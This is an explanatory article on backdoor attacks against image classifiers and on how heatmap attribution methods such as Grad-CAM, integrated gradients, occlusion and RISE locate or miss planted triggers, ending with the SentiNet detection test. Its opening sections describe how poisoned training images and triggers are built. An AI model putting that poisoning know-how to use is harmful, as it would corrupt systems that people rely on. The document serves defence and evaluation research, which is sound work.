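# Heatmaps for Locating Backdoor Triggers, and How Far They Can Be Trusted as Explanations

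## Backdoors, triggers and heatmaps

In machine learning, a backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives an output that the attacker chose. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. The trigger can be as simple as a bright square in one corner of the picture.

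A heatmap, or saliency map, is an array the size of the picture that scores each part of the picture by its estimated effect on one of the classifier's outputs. People mostly use heatmaps to explain why a classifier chose a label, but heatmaps can also be used in security to locate backdoor triggers. If a small square in the corner decides the label, the square should score high, and an inspector could find it without knowing what to look for. How well this works depends on what the scores measure and on whether the trigger is compact and present in the picture.

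### How a backdoor gets into a classifier

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits the first backdoor attack of this kind to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They start from the fact that training a large network is expensive, so many users hire an outside company to do it or download a finished model. Such a user accepts the model if it is accurate enough on images held back for testing. The attacker therefore has to deliver a network that does well on those images and misbehaves only on images with the trigger. The user has also fixed the number and size of the layers, so the attacker cannot add a separate trigger detector and has to train the network's ordinary weights to recognise the trigger.

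An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. She copies some of the training images, puts the trigger on each copy, and changes the copy's label to the target label, which is the output the backdoor is meant to force. She then trains the network on the enlarged set. The training procedure can stay the same. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) explain in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* that training minimises one sum of errors over clean and poisoned examples, so the network learns the correct classes from the clean examples and the false rule from the poisoned ones. They call the share of poisoned examples in the whole set the poisoning ratio.

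Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, write the step of putting the trigger on an image as

x' = (1 − M)·x + M·Δ

Here x is the clean image and x' the stamped one. Δ is an array that holds the trigger's pixel values. M, the mask, is an array of numbers between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the trigger shows at each place, and the multiplication goes pixel by pixel. Take a grey-scale image of three by three pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and a trigger that consists of one white pixel at the bottom right:

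```
x                M            Δ            x'
0.2  0.4  0.3    0  0  0      0  0  0      0.2  0.4  0.3
0.5  0.6  0.4    0  0  0      0  0  0      0.5  0.6  0.4
0.1  0.3  0.2    0  0  1      0  0  1      0.1  0.3  1.0
```

At the bottom right the mask is 1, so the new value is (1 − 1)·0.2 + 1·1 = 1.0, which turns a dark pixel white. Everywhere else the mask is 0, so the old value stays. For the centre pixel, this gives (1 − 0)·0.6 + 0·0 = 0.6. If x had the label "cat" and the target label is "dog", then x' goes into the training set with the label "dog".

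Two numbers describe how well the attack worked. Accuracy on clean inputs should stay close to that of a network without a backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target label. Guo and colleagues exclude images of the target class because the model would assign them that label even without a backdoor, which would inflate the rate.

Gu and colleagues trained networks whose backdoors worked on most triggered images and barely reduced accuracy on clean ones. They used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger, and trained one network for each of the 90 ways to mislabel one digit as another. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of triggered digits did not receive the false label. The results were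 less extreme with traffic signs. A yellow square the size of a Post-it note made the network label 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs, while average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

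An attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling the whole training run. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes an attacker who knows neither the network nor the rest of the data and can only add a few images to the training set. Adding 57 images of faces with purple sunglasses drawn on them to a face-recognition set of around 600,000 images was enough for a success rate above 90%. In what Guo and colleagues call a clean-label attack, the attacker does not control the labels of the images she adds. NIST notes that clean-label attacks usually require more poisoned images.

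Few cases have been documented outside the laboratory. NIST lists poisoning incidents that involved Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal, none of which is an image classifier. In the experiments described here, researchers planted the backdoors themselves.

### Kinds of trigger

The corner pixel, the yellow square and the sunglasses are local triggers, or patches. The mask is 1 on a small region and 0 elsewhere, so a box around that region contains the whole trigger. Patches also work as physical objects, although the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that stickers and sunglasses are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality.

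A blended trigger covers the whole picture faintly. Chen and colleagues mixed a Hello Kitty cartoon, or a sheet of random noise, into each photograph using α·k + (1 − α)·x, where k is the pattern and α the strength of the blend. This is the stamping formula with the mask equal to α at every pixel. In the three-by-three image with α = 0.1, the bottom right pixel would go from 0.2 to only 0.28, and the centre, where Δ is black, from 0.6 to 0.54. The attacker can use a low α in training to keep the poisoned images inconspicuous, then a higher α at the time of the attack to make success more likely. In Chen and colleagues' face-recognition experiments, 115 blended images were enough for a success rate above 80%.

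With either kind, every triggered image contains the same Δ. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) calls an attack sample-specific if any two different images receive different triggers, and describes one such attack. One neural network, an encoder, hides a short piece of text, such as the name of the target label, in an image as invisible noise, and a second network is trained to recover the text. The noise spreads over the whole image, and its exact form depends on the image. The poisoned images share the hidden text, but no fixed set of pixels holds it.

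*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a warp as the trigger, which makes the picture look very slightly bent. The method starts from a coarse grid of small random displacements, four by four in the experiments, interpolates it smoothly to the size of the picture, and shifts every pixel by the resulting amount. Nothing is added to the picture, so there is no Δ and the stamping formula does not apply. Networks trained in the standard way tended to learn pixel-level artefacts of the procedure instead of the warp, so Nguyen and Tran also trained on pictures bent by other random fields, with their correct labels. This forced the network to learn the one particular warp. The attack succeeded on 98.8% to 99.9% of triggered images across four datasets. People asked to tell warped pictures from clean ones got 28% of them wrong, against less than 8% for each of four older kinds of trigger.

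### What a heatmap takes in

An attribution method, which computes a heatmap, needs a model, an input and a chosen output. For example, if a model labels a triggered photograph of a cat as a dog, the heatmaps for "cat" and "dog" differ, and an inspector looking for the trigger should use the one for "dog". *Saliency Cards* (2022), a proposed format for documenting these methods, treats dependence on the input, on the label and on the model as three separate properties to test, because a method may have one but not another.

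Some heatmap methods compute derivatives, which requires access to the network's weights, while others only change the input and observe the output. Both produce an array of numbers that a program draws as colour over the picture. Lin and colleagues show that these heatmaps can be misleading. Their model classifies a photograph of a harvester as "tench", a kind of fish, because of a yellow square stamped in the corner, but one of their heatmaps for the stamped photograph has its hot spot on the hay.

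### What "the model responds here" can mean

People commonly read a bright region in a heatmap as "the model responds here". That phrase can mean at least three different things, and one can be true of a region without the others being true.

It may mean that the content of the region correlates with the output over many inputs. Pictures of cows tend to have grass in them, so green in the lower half goes with the output "cow" even if the classifier looks only at the animal. Correlation alone cannot distinguish that classifier from one that has learned to rely on the grass. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which closes a multi-year US intelligence research programme on backdoors, found that models do learn shortcuts like the grass without any attacker, and that someone could exploit these "natural trojans" much like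 planted ones. Correlation can also miss a backdoor altogether. Gu and colleagues checked that the bottom right corner is dark in all their clean digits, so over clean images the corner never varies and cannot correlate with the output.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) defines saliency, in the sense of local sensitivity, as ∂f(x)/∂x_i, the rate at which the output f changes when input feature i changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) shows how sensitivity differs from contribution, using the output sin(X₁) + cos(X₂) at the point where both inputs are 0. The derivative there is 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, so the output is sensitive only to X₁. But the output is 0 + 1, so all of it comes from the X₂ term. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*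 (2024) concludes that plain gradient methods are unsuitable for measuring how much a feature contributed to a particular prediction.

The effect of removal is the third candidate, and the closest to what most people mean by a cause. To measure it, one replaces the region with something neutral and records how much the output changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives a one-variable function for which removal and sensitivity give completely different results, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for all larger x. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, although returning x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. A strong trigger may well behave the same way. If the network is already certain of the target label, dimming the square a little does not change the output, even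 though deleting it would change the output drastically.

Removing pixels to measure their importance requires choosing what replaces them (the baseline), and the result depends on how many are removed at once. Suppose a trigger of nine pixels still works when any eight are present. Removing the pixels one at a time would give each a score of zero, even though removing all nine would restore the correct label. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports a milder form of this problem in a test that deleted pixels in the order in which two methods ranked them. After about 20 deletions, following the ranking from a method that hides one pixel at a time affected the output less than following the ranking from a gradient-based method. The paper suggests that the first method better describes each pixel in isolation, while the second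 better describes the effect of many together. It adds that one number per pixel is, in general, not enough to express such interactions.

For the digits with the bright corner pixel, we can infer the effect of removing the pixel from the figures already given. Darkening it restores the clean image, which the network nearly always classifies correctly. Those figures don't determine the derivative at that pixel.

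### Three tasks that are easily confused

Heatmaps are best suited to inspecting a suspect input, such as a photograph that a deployed system has just classified, to find which part of it, if any, is a trigger. If there is a trigger, it is among the pixels that the heatmap scores. Nguyen and Tran call defences of this sort testing-time defences and distinguish them from model defences, which check a network before anyone uses it.

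Someone checking a network before use usually has only clean inputs and wants to know whether the model has a backdoor. Heatmaps of clean images cannot mark the trigger, because those images don't contain it. At most, the maps may look odd across many images; NIST mentions NeuronInspect, which compares features of explanations and looks for outliers. The TrojAI programme worked on this problem mainly through two other strategies. Weight analysis searches the parameters for statistical anomalies without running the model on any input. Trigger inversion works backwards to find a pattern that activates the backdoor, and Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the more successful of the two, especially as models grew. Abbasi and colleagues list deciding whether a backdoor exists and estimating its trigger as separate goals for a defender, and a method can achieve one without the other.

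Before an attack, an attacker may want to predict where a small trigger would work best, and a defender might want the same prediction to know which regions to guard. NIST describes work by Severi and colleagues that used explanation methods to build small triggers for poisoning malware classifiers. For images, a heatmap supports this prediction less directly than it seems to. A high score on a clean image reflects the content already there, such as a cat's ear. Experiments would have to show whether a foreign pattern pasted over the ear during training makes a stronger backdoor than the same pattern in an empty corner.

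### Why students of explanation plant triggers

Researchers with no interest in security also use backdoored models to test heatmaps. With an ordinary photograph, nobody knows which pixels led the classifier to its label, so there is little to check a heatmap against. If a classifier recognizes cows by the grass around them, a person judging by what looks sensible may reject a correct heatmap that highlights the grass and accept a false one that highlights the cow. Planted triggers are a rare exception because the experimenter chooses the pattern and its position, and can confirm that adding it changes the label and removing it changes the label back. Lin and colleagues trained 36 backdoored networks to compare seven attribution methods in this way, and *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) extends the idea to blended and sample-specific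 triggers.

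## How the heatmaps are computed

Lin and colleagues compared seven attribution methods, four that use derivatives and three that only change the picture. They did not include integrated gradients, which uses derivatives, or RISE, which only changes the picture. The methods can disagree completely about the same trigger, even one of just two cells, mainly because they treat pixels that act together differently.

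### A trigger with two cells

Call the cells a and b. Each is 1 when the trigger is in the picture and 0 when it is not, and f is the network's score for the target label. Consider two networks:

```
either cell suffices:    f = min(1, a + b)
both cells are needed:   f = max(0, a + b − 1)
```

Both functions give 1 when the whole trigger is present and 0 when none of it is. With only one cell present, the first still gives 1 and the second gives 0. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses the first function as an example to criticise older heatmaps. An inspector would want both cells to stand out in both networks, since both belong to the trigger.

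### Input gradients and two attempts to clean them up

The simplest heatmap is the input gradient, R_i = ∂f/∂x_i, which is the sensitivity defined earlier, computed for every pixel x_i. The computer runs the picture forward through the network and then works back from the chosen output with the chain rule. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, describe each backward step with a formula equivalent to

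r_(l−1) = W_l D_l r_l

Here r_l is the gradient at layer l, W_l contains the layer's weights, and D_l is a matrix of zeros and ones that marks which of the layer's units were active. Many networks apply the ReLU function to each unit's value. ReLU is flat for negative inputs, so no gradient passes back through an inactive unit. The last step gives r_0, the heatmap. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the number of pixels.

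On the triggered picture, a + b = 2. The function min(1, a + b) is flat there, so the gradient is 0 for both cells, and the heatmap omits a trigger that completely determines the label. This failure is called saturation. If both cells are needed, f equals a + b − 1 around that point, and each cell gets a gradient of 1. The gradient therefore misses the backdoor that is harder to disable because it still works when one cell is removed.

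Gradients can also change abruptly. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a unit whose output is 0 until its input x reaches 10 and x − 10 after that, so the gradient jumps from 0 to 1 there. People often multiply the gradient by the pixel value to account for the pixel's brightness, and that product jumps from 0 to just over 10 even though the output is still close to 0. According to the survey *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025), maps of raw gradients are often noisy and lack sharpness.

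Guided backpropagation produces cleaner pictures by discarding negative values on the way back:

r_(l−1) = W_l D_l max(0, r_l)

The rule takes about as much computation as the plain gradient. It can miss pixels that lower the score, and it does not help with saturation, since it can only remove parts of the gradient. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) point out in *Grad-CAM* that in a photograph of a cat and a dog, the guided maps for the two labels are nearly identical, which defeats the purpose of computing a map for the target label.

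Zheng and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of why guided maps look so good. In a network with one hidden layer and random weights, each unit's weights can be pictured as an arrow. ReLU switches off the units whose arrows point away from the input. The plain gradient adds up the remaining arrows, some with positive and some with negative coefficients. The guided rule drops those with negative coefficients, and the sum of the rest points roughly towards the input. With enough units, the heatmap approximates the input image. A trigger may therefore look crisp in a guided map just because its edges are crisp in the image.

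SmoothGrad keeps the plain gradient and averages it over n copies of the picture with a little random noise added to each:

R_i = (1/n) · Σ_k ∂f/∂x_i, taken at x + ε_k

where ε_k is the noise in copy k. This suppresses jumps that occur at one exact input and not at its neighbours, and it costs n times as much as one gradient. It does little about deep saturation. For the network in which either cell suffices, the noise would have to lower a + b from 2 to below 1 before any copy had a non-zero gradient.

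### Grad-CAM and its coarse grid

Grad-CAM takes its derivatives at a layer inside the network instead of at the pixels. A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, which are small grids that each record how strongly one learned pattern occurs at each place. Write A^k for the k-th feature map, Z for the number of cells in it, and y for the score of the chosen label before conversion to a probability. Selvaraju and colleagues first give each feature map a weight, the mean of the gradient over its cells, and then add up the weighted maps and set negative values to zero:

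w_k = (1/Z) · Σ_ij ∂y/∂A^k_ij

L = ReLU( Σ_k w_k A^k )

Suppose there are only two feature maps, with two by two cells each. The first responds to a yellow square and has a weight of 0.5 for the target label, and the second responds to cats' ears and has a weight of −0.2:

```
feature map 1    feature map 2    weighted sum     after ReLU
0    0           3    0           −0.6   0         0    0
0    4           0    0            0     2         0    2
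```

The ear counts as evidence against the target label, so ReLU sets it to zero, and only the bottom right cell remains. Interpolation then enlarges the grid to the size of the picture. The method needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

When Selvaraju and colleagues left out the ReLU step, their error in locating objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. They attribute the increase to negative values, which mark areas that support other labels.

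The heatmap's grid is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 and AlexNet, according to Selvaraju and colleagues. On a picture 224 pixels wide, each cell corresponds to 16 pixels, and interpolation spreads a single hot cell into a spot about 32 pixels wide. A trigger of three pixels and one of fifteen could produce the same spot, so the spot's size indicates little about the size of a small trigger. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that the method failed to highlight some very thin bicycles because of its low resolution. Each cell also responds to an area of the picture larger than its own 16 pixels, so the pattern that activated it may lie partly outside the highlighted patch.

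An earlier layer would give a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues computed maps at successive layers of both networks and found that localisation got steadily worse closer to the input. They attribute this to units in early layers responding to small local features, such as edges, while those in the last layers respond to patterns tied to particular classes. By that reasoning, a trigger that is a plain coloured square might be an exception, since an early layer could already detect it. Layer-CAM, a later variant that Nguyen and colleagues describe, combines maps from several depths to get both detail and class information. Guided Grad-CAM instead multiplies the enlarged map by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel. The product is sharp, but Shrikumar and colleagues note that it has the same defects as guided backpropagation.

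Averaging the gradients can hide a trigger too. Suppose a feature map has a gradient of 1.95 in the trigger's cell and −0.01 in each of the other 195 cells. The gradients average to zero, so the feature map gets a weight of zero and adds nothing to the heatmap, even in the trigger's cell. This could happen if a pattern activates the backdoor in one corner and counts slightly against the target label elsewhere. Saturation also affects Grad-CAM, because gradients that are all zero average to zero.

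The method also requires a network with convolutional feature maps. Nguyen and colleagues explain that it does not suit vision transformers, which divide the picture into patches and let all the patches exchange information through a mechanism called attention. Heatmaps for those networks commonly start from the attention weights, and some combine them with gradients.

### Integrated gradients and the baseline

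Integrated gradients deal with saturation by looking at gradients before the output reaches its ceiling. The user chooses a baseline x⁰, often a black picture, and the computer fades from the baseline to the actual picture x, collecting gradients on the way. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced the method, defines the score of pixel i in a form equivalent to

IG_i = (x_i − x⁰_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i dt, with the gradient taken at x⁰ + t(x − x⁰)

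At t = 0 the picture is the baseline, and at t = 1 it is the original. For the two-cell trigger with baseline 0, both cells equal t, so a + b = 2t. If either cell suffices, the gradient for a is 1 until t = 0.5 and 0 afterwards, and if both are needed, it is 0 until t = 0.5 and 1 afterwards. The average is 0.5 in both cases, and cell b gets the same score by symmetry. The two scores therefore add up to 1 in both networks, which is the full difference between f at the original picture and f at the baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls this property completeness and proves it for any function that is differentiable almost everywhere.

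In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. The paper reports that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the exact value. By completeness, the scores should add up to the difference between the two outputs. If they don't, the sum needs more points.

The even split between the cells depends on their values being equal. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁. A trigger that needs two cells, one brighter than the other, could therefore show up as a single cell. The paper compares this with the Shapley–Shubik method, which switches inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, averages over all possible orders, and gives each input 0.5. The paper calls the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective". The Shapley–Shubik method also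 needs far more computation, since a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network for a picture of 100 by 100 pixels.

Mathematical arguments have not settled which method is right. The original paper presented integrated gradients as the only method of its class that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples to its uniqueness claims, and they prove four replacement uniqueness results. One of these requires completeness, linearity (the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores), a score of zero for any input the function ignores, and a condition that combines symmetry with monotonicity. Such results determine how to divide the difference between two outputs, but the user still chooses the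 baseline, which determines what that difference is.

The choice of baseline matters because any pixel with the same value as the baseline scores zero. Lin and colleagues code black pixels as 0, so with a black baseline, x_i − x⁰_i = 0 for every black pixel of a trigger, and its score is zero whatever the gradients are. A white baseline would solve this problem for black triggers, but white triggers would then score zero.

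An all-black picture already contains a black square in the corner. If the backdoor responds to the square there too, the network's score for the target label is high at both ends of the path, and the heatmap's scores add up to almost zero even though the trigger controls the label. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* advises checking that the output at the baseline is close to zero, which would catch this case if the inspector checks the output for the target label.

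Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking what one wants to measure differences against. For finding a trigger, the obvious choice is the same picture without the trigger. A researcher who planted the trigger has that picture, but using it as the baseline makes x_i − x⁰_i non-zero only on the trigger, so the map could not mark anything else and the test would be worthless. An inspector doesn't have that picture. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that use random noise or training images as baselines. Averaging over several baselines makes it unlikely that a trigger pixel matches all of them, but it multiplies the computation required.

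DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, also uses a baseline but needs only one backward pass. It records each unit's value for the baseline and for the picture, then replaces the unit's gradient with the change in its output divided by the change in its input. In the network where either cell suffices, f can be computed as 1 − h, where the unit h = max(0, 1 − a − b). Between baseline and picture, the input of h changes by −2 and its output by −1, a ratio of 0.5, so each cell gets a score of 0.5. One drawback is that two networks with identical outputs can get different DeepLIFT scores.

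### Covering parts of the picture

Perturbation methods measure the effect of removal directly. Occlusion slides a window across the picture, replaces what is under it with a fixed colour, and records the drop in the score:

O_i = f(x) − f(x with the window around i replaced)

This takes many runs. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) used a window of 64 by 64 pixels that moved in steps of 8. If the window stays inside a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it has 21 positions in each direction, which makes 441 runs.

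If the window covers one cell of the two-cell trigger at a time, the results match those of the gradient. When either cell suffices, covering one leaves f at 1, so both cells score 0. When both are needed, covering one brings f to 0, so both score 1. A window that covers both cells gives a drop of 1 in either network. Occlusion can therefore reveal a redundant trigger if the window is large enough, but a large window blurs the map. For example, if a trigger 20 pixels wide stops working as soon as the window touches it, a 64-pixel window gives a drop at positions spanning about 84 pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues tried windows from 10 to 90 pixels wide and considered 35 a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness.

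Feature ablation divides the picture into groups of pixels and replaces one group at a time. This takes one run per group, plus one for the original picture. If a and b are in the same group, that group scores 1 in both networks. If they are in different groups, the results are the same as when covering single cells. The map therefore depends on how someone divided the picture before knowing where the trigger was.

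LIME covers several groups at the same time and fits a linear formula to the outputs. The groups are usually superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. If m_j is 1 when patch j is visible and 0 when it is covered, LIME looks for the numbers w that make

w₀ + Σ_j w_j m_j

as close as possible to f over a random sample of coverings, and the heatmap shows w_j for each patch. Petsiuk and colleagues used 1,000 samples per picture. They criticise the reliance on superpixels, which may not coincide with the region that matters. A faint trigger, for example, may share a patch with part of the background.

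The two-cell trigger can be covered in four ways. If all four coverings count equally, the best fit gives each cell a weight of 0.5 in both networks. The fits differ only in w₀, which the heatmap doesn't show. It is 0.25 when either cell suffices and −0.25 when both are needed. But LIME normally gives more weight to coverings that leave most of the picture visible, since it is meant to describe the network near the original picture. As the weight of the covering that hides both cells approaches zero, the cells' scores in the network where either suffices fall from 0.5 to 0. This is a simple case of an objection in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, that LIME's samples may never leave the flat part of the function.

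All these methods share the baseline problem, since covering a black trigger with black changes nothing. The replacement can also introduce new evidence. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may classify an oval region on a plain background as a balloon. Blurring avoids sharp edges, but they found that a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings. A score may also drop merely because no training image contained a grey rectangle.

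### RISE as a correlation map

RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, is the plainest way to measure how the visibility of a pixel goes together with the output. It covers random parts of the picture thousands of times, and gives each pixel the average output over the runs in which it was visible:

S_i = E[ f(x·m) | m_i = 1 ]

Here m is a random mask with 1 for visible pixels and 0 for covered ones, and E is the average over masks. Runs that cover pixel i have m_i = 0, so one can also compute the score by adding up f(x·m)·m_i over all N runs and dividing by N·p, where p is the chance that a pixel is visible. The heatmap is then a sum of the masks, each weighted by the output it produced.

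Covering each pixel independently would produce speckled images unlike those the network was trained on, and the number of possible masks would be enormous. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore start from a grid of seven by seven cells and keep each cell with probability one half. They enlarge the grid smoothly to 256 by 256 pixels and crop a 224 by 224 square at a random offset, so that the cell borders fall in different places each time. The smoothing produces mask values between 0 and 1, which dim a pixel instead of hiding it. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that, if this smoothing is ignored, a pixel's score is exactly the mean prediction when that pixel is included.

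The link to correlation takes one line of algebra. The covariance of the output with m_i is E[f·m_i] − p·E[f], and since E[f·m_i] = p·S_i,

S_i = E[f] + cov(f, m_i) / p

E[f] and p are the same for every pixel, so RISE ranks pixels by the covariance between m_i and the output. Every m_i has the same variance, so ranking by correlation gives the same order. This correlation can be interpreted causally because the masks are random, unlike the correlation between grass and the label "cow". The average effect of revealing a pixel is the mean output with it visible minus the mean output with it hidden.

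Suppose each cell of the two-cell trigger is visible half the time. If either cell suffices, f is always 1 when a is visible and averages 0.5 when a is hidden. If both are needed, the averages are 0.5 and 0. The difference is 0.5 in both networks, and the same is true for b. RISE plots only the average with the pixel visible. In the first network, each trigger cell therefore scores 1, and a background pixel that has no effect scores 0.75. In the second, the scores are 0.5 and 0.25. The two maps look the same after a program stretches the colours to the full range.

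| Method | Score of each cell when either suffices | Score of each cell when both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion, one cell at a time | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Random covering, visible minus hidden | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients and random covering find the trigger in both networks, but their scores do not show how the cells work together. The gradient and single-cell occlusion distinguish the two networks but miss one of the triggers. An inspector can learn more by computing both kinds of map, because a region that scores high under random covering and low under occlusion with a small window may well hold a redundant trigger.

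Integrated gradients and random covering no longer agree when there are more cells. With nine equally bright cells that are all needed, the corresponding function max(0, sum − 8) gives each cell an integrated gradient of 1/9, or about 0.11. Under random covering, only one mask in 512 leaves all nine visible, and the difference for each cell falls to 1/256. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16, of which about eight would show the complete trigger, so the whole map would depend on those eight runs. Compact triggers are mostly unaffected, because a cell of the RISE grid is 32 pixels wide and a trigger smaller than that touches at most four cells. A blended trigger touches every cell, and how badly this affects RISE depends on how much of the pattern the network needs.

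The method's main computational burden is the number of runs, which is 4,000 for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, a deeper network. Petsiuk and colleagues report that some maps are still noisy, especially when the objects in a picture differ in size, and attribute this partly to the limited sample of masks.

### Choices that change the picture

Two people can apply the same method to the same network and photograph and get different heatmaps, because the formula leaves several choices open.

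One choice is whether to keep the sign of the scores. A white trigger pixel usually has a positive gradient for the target label, since making it brighter strengthens the trigger, while a black one has a negative gradient. If the program draws only positive values, the black pixel disappears, whereas absolute values show both. Colour pictures have three values per pixel, and the signs of their gradients can differ too. A yellow trigger is high in red and green and low in blue, so its gradients may be positive for the first two and negative for the third, and adding them up would then cancel part of the score. But absolute values lose information. In a map of an eye scan in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the edges of the lesions have positive scores and their interiors negative ones, which suggests that the network responds to the boundary. Absolute values would have made each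 lesion look uniform. For backdoored networks, Yang and colleagues chose absolute values for gradient methods and signed ones for Grad-CAM and integrated gradients.

Another choice is which output to explain, the logit or the probability. The logit z_c is the raw score for label c, and the probability p_c comes from comparing it with the logits of all the other labels. The gradient of the probability is

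∂p_c/∂x_i = p_c · ( ∂z_c/∂x_i − Σ_j p_j · ∂z_j/∂x_i )

The subtraction removes pixels that raise all the logits equally, so a map of the probability shows which pixels favour this label over the others. But when p_c is close to 1, the sum nearly equals ∂z_c/∂x_i, and the difference almost vanishes. Covering methods also register little change when the probability is this high. Suppose there are two labels, with logits of 12 for the target and 2 for the other, and covering half the trigger lowers the 12 to 8. The target's logit falls by a third, but its probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.9975. This is a reason to prefer logits for strong triggers, though Yang and colleagues found that Grad-CAM did better with probabilities on their backdoored networks.

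The last step is to convert the scores to colours. Programs first rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1, as Zheng and colleagues mention, so the highest score in any picture gets the hottest colour, whether it was 0.9 or 0.004 before rescaling. A clean photograph therefore has a bright spot too, and the inspector has to look at the original scores to find out whether the spot means anything. The colours also have no fixed meaning. In one figure by Selvaraju and colleagues, the evidence for a label is red in the Grad-CAM maps and blue in the occlusion maps beside them.

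## Locating a trigger in a suspect input

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) tests whether the region a heatmap highlights is a trigger by cutting it out of the suspect picture, pasting it onto clean pictures, and counting how many of those the model now gives the suspect picture's label. A patch trigger should produce that label on any picture, while an ordinary feature such as a cat's ear should not make the model label a photograph of a bus as a cat.

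They target malicious patches in general. Besides backdoor triggers, these include adversarial patches, which an attacker computes to fool a network that nobody has tampered with. The defender needs access to the network's gradients and a set of clean pictures, but no example of an attack.

### From the heatmap to a candidate region

In one experiment, a face-recognition network labels any face as "A.J. Buckley" if a certain small square appears in the bottom right corner. The Grad-CAM map for that label can cover the face as well as the square, so Chou and colleagues also compute maps for other labels and remove the areas that the maps have in common.

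To choose the other labels, they divide the picture with selective search, an algorithm that proposes segments based on the edges and patterns in a scene, and run the network on each segment separately. A segment that leaves out the trigger should get a label that fits its content. They keep the k labels with the highest confidence, excluding the label of the whole picture. They advise setting k slightly higher than the number of classes a picture usually contains, and use k = 2 for ImageNet, whose pictures contain about 1.5.

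They then compute a Grad-CAM map for the suspect label and for each of the k others, and turn each map into a mask that is 1 wherever the heat exceeds 15% of that map's maximum. Subtracting another label's mask from the suspect label's mask leaves the area that supports only the suspect label. Here is the calculation for a row of five cells, with invented values, where the face is in the second and third cells and the trigger in the last:

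```
heat for the suspect label    0.1   0.5   0.4   0.0   1.0
mask                           0     1     1     0     1
heat for another label        0.0   0.8   0.6   0.1   0.0
mask                           0     1     1     0     0
difference                     0     0     0     0     1
```

With k = 2, this gives three candidate regions: the original mask and two differences. Keeping the original is useful because subtraction would remove the trigger if another label's map covered it.

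### The paste test and the inert pattern

Chou and colleagues paste each candidate region onto 100 clean pictures and count how many receive the suspect label. The count is hard to interpret when the region is large. A truck that fills most of a clean photograph will change the label of nearly any picture it is pasted onto, as a trigger would, because it covers most of the original picture.

They therefore repeat the test with an inert pattern. They fill the same region with random noise, paste it in the same way, and record how confident the network is on average in the labels it predicts. If confidence stays high, the region is too small to hide the objects underneath, so any label changes in the paste test must come from the region's content. If confidence drops, covering the objects may be enough to explain the changes. The counts below are invented for illustration:

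| Region pasted onto 100 clean pictures | Pictures that receive the suspect label | Average confidence with noise in the region |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger, 3% of the picture | 96 | 0.92 |
| Truck, 60% of the picture | 88 | 0.30 |
| Cat's ear, 3% of the picture | 4 | 0.93 |

Without the right-hand column, the truck would look almost as suspicious as the trigger.

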